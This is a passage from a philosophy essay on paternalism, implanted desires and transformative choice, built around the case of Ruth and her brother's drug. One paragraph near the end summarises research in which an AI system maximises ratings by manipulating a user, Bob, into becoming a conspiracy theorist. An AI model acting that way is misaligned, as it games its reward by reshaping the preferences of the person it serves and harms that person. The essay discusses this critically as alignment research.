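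To justify the drug, her brother needs a premise that joins the two claims. He could say that if a change would be good for someone, others may bring it about without that person's agreement. The conversion account doesn't support this premise, and even some defenders of paternalism accept only a restricted version of it. In *A New Normative Defense of Hard Paternalism*, Pope justifies paternalism by its benefits rather than by consent, but only under seven conditions.

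Berlin's ruler relies on a different and more dangerous premise, that the person's real self has already agreed. If Ruth's brother admits that he is overriding her wishes, he has to explain why the benefit is great enough, but he may see nothing to explain if he believes he is carrying them out.

A critic could reply that people don't keep the claims separate in practice. Those who are sure that others can't see a reason may lose patience with asking them. If only converts can recognise the reason, nobody else can check whether it exists. These are good grounds for suspicion when someone with power over Ruth tells her that she has reasons she can't see. But they don't show that there are no such reasons, and people have also used desires that everyone already has, such as the desire for safety, to excuse coercion.

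A friend may tell Ruth what she thinks Ruth is missing, lend her books, invite her to spend a week at the college, or examine the choice with her in the way Khader recommends, all without first asking her to agree to a new outlook. Ruth can see what her friend is doing and can refuse. The friend also needn't try to convert her. As Faulkner points out, finding someone's outlook alien doesn't always oblige us to change it, because people can live by very different and respectable values.

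### Implanted and cheap desires in the rival accounts

The case of Ruth's brother is also a problem for philosophers who judge choices by present desires. If he drugged her yesterday and this morning she wants more than anything to stare at a wall, then on their view it is rational for her to do so. They can say she should have refused the drug yesterday, because she wanted other things then, but those desires no longer count.

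A defender of the present-desire account can reply, as with the deferential wife's upbringing, that calling Ruth's choice rational doesn't excuse her brother. That is a good reply, but a defender of the conversion account can make it too. He can also deny that the drug gave Ruth any reason to stare at the wall, because it may have made her care about something that isn't worth caring about. So implanted desires are, if anything, a bigger problem for the present-desire account.

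Judging by informed desires doesn't protect Ruth much more, because she may know every fact about the wall and still love it. A manipulator could make a desire pass Brandt's test by implanting it too firmly for reflection to remove. Berlin's warning applies here too, since a ruler could easily claim to speak for a person's fully informed self.

Richard Arneson has raised a related problem for theories on which a person's good consists in getting what she wants. If people are better off when more of their desires are satisfied, it seems we could benefit them by giving them desires that are easy to satisfy.

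Parfit imagined a drug so addictive that you would wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire would be neither pleasant nor painful as long as you satisfied it within the hour, and you would have a lifetime supply. If every satisfied desire makes your life better, and stronger desires count for more, becoming addicted would greatly improve your life. Parfit suggested counting instead what you want for your life as a whole. Most people would rather not be addicted, even with a guaranteed supply, though a stronger drug might change that preference too.

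Another reply is Dorsey's argument that adapting isn't a fault in itself. If we object to Ruth's love of the wall, we must be objecting to something else, such as how little her new life contains or what her brother did to her. Someone who thinks that only satisfying desires makes a life good can condemn her brother for drugging her. But they can't say that Ruth's life is bad for her because it contains so little, and they have to admit that the drug may have made her better off.

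Governments already influence choices in milder ways. A nudge makes one option easier or more noticeable without forbidding the others, as when an employer enrols workers in a pension scheme unless they opt out. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off by their own judgment. L. A. Paul and Sunstein later saw a difficulty with nudges that lead to transformative experiences. People may approve of such a nudge only because it has changed their values.

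Pettigrew looks for a better test, drawing on his weighted average of what a person's different selves want. Suppose a government letter nudges Ruth into accepting her college place. Her approval at 30 wouldn't be enough to justify the letter, since what she wants at 20 would count too. But it matters who sets the weights, because a government that could choose them for Ruth could give her present self almost no weight.

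Designers of AI systems that both learn and influence what people want face a similar problem. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a system that can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob at first rates this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at 100. If the system adds up his ratings as he makes them, it does best by converting him whenever it plans over at least three steps. If only his final ratings count, one step is enough. A system that follows his initial ratings would leave him alone, but if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, it would work to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either encourages unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious. One lets the system act only if each of Bob's possible selves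 would rate the result at least as highly as inaction, so in this example it can only do nothing. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that changes in preferences should be ones people endorse on reflection, with limits that guard against manipulation. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes and concludes that designers need to understand what causes them. In experiments reported in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), tying a system more closely to people's past preferences made the population worse off.

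If others were allowed to influence Ruth only when all her possible selves would welcome it, neither a college recruiter nor her elders could try to persuade her, because those selves disagree. This rule is easier to apply to Bob, because we can imagine switching his system off. But Ruth's elders have already spent 20 years teaching her that women shouldn't study, and if everyone now leaves her alone, she will decide based on what they taught her.
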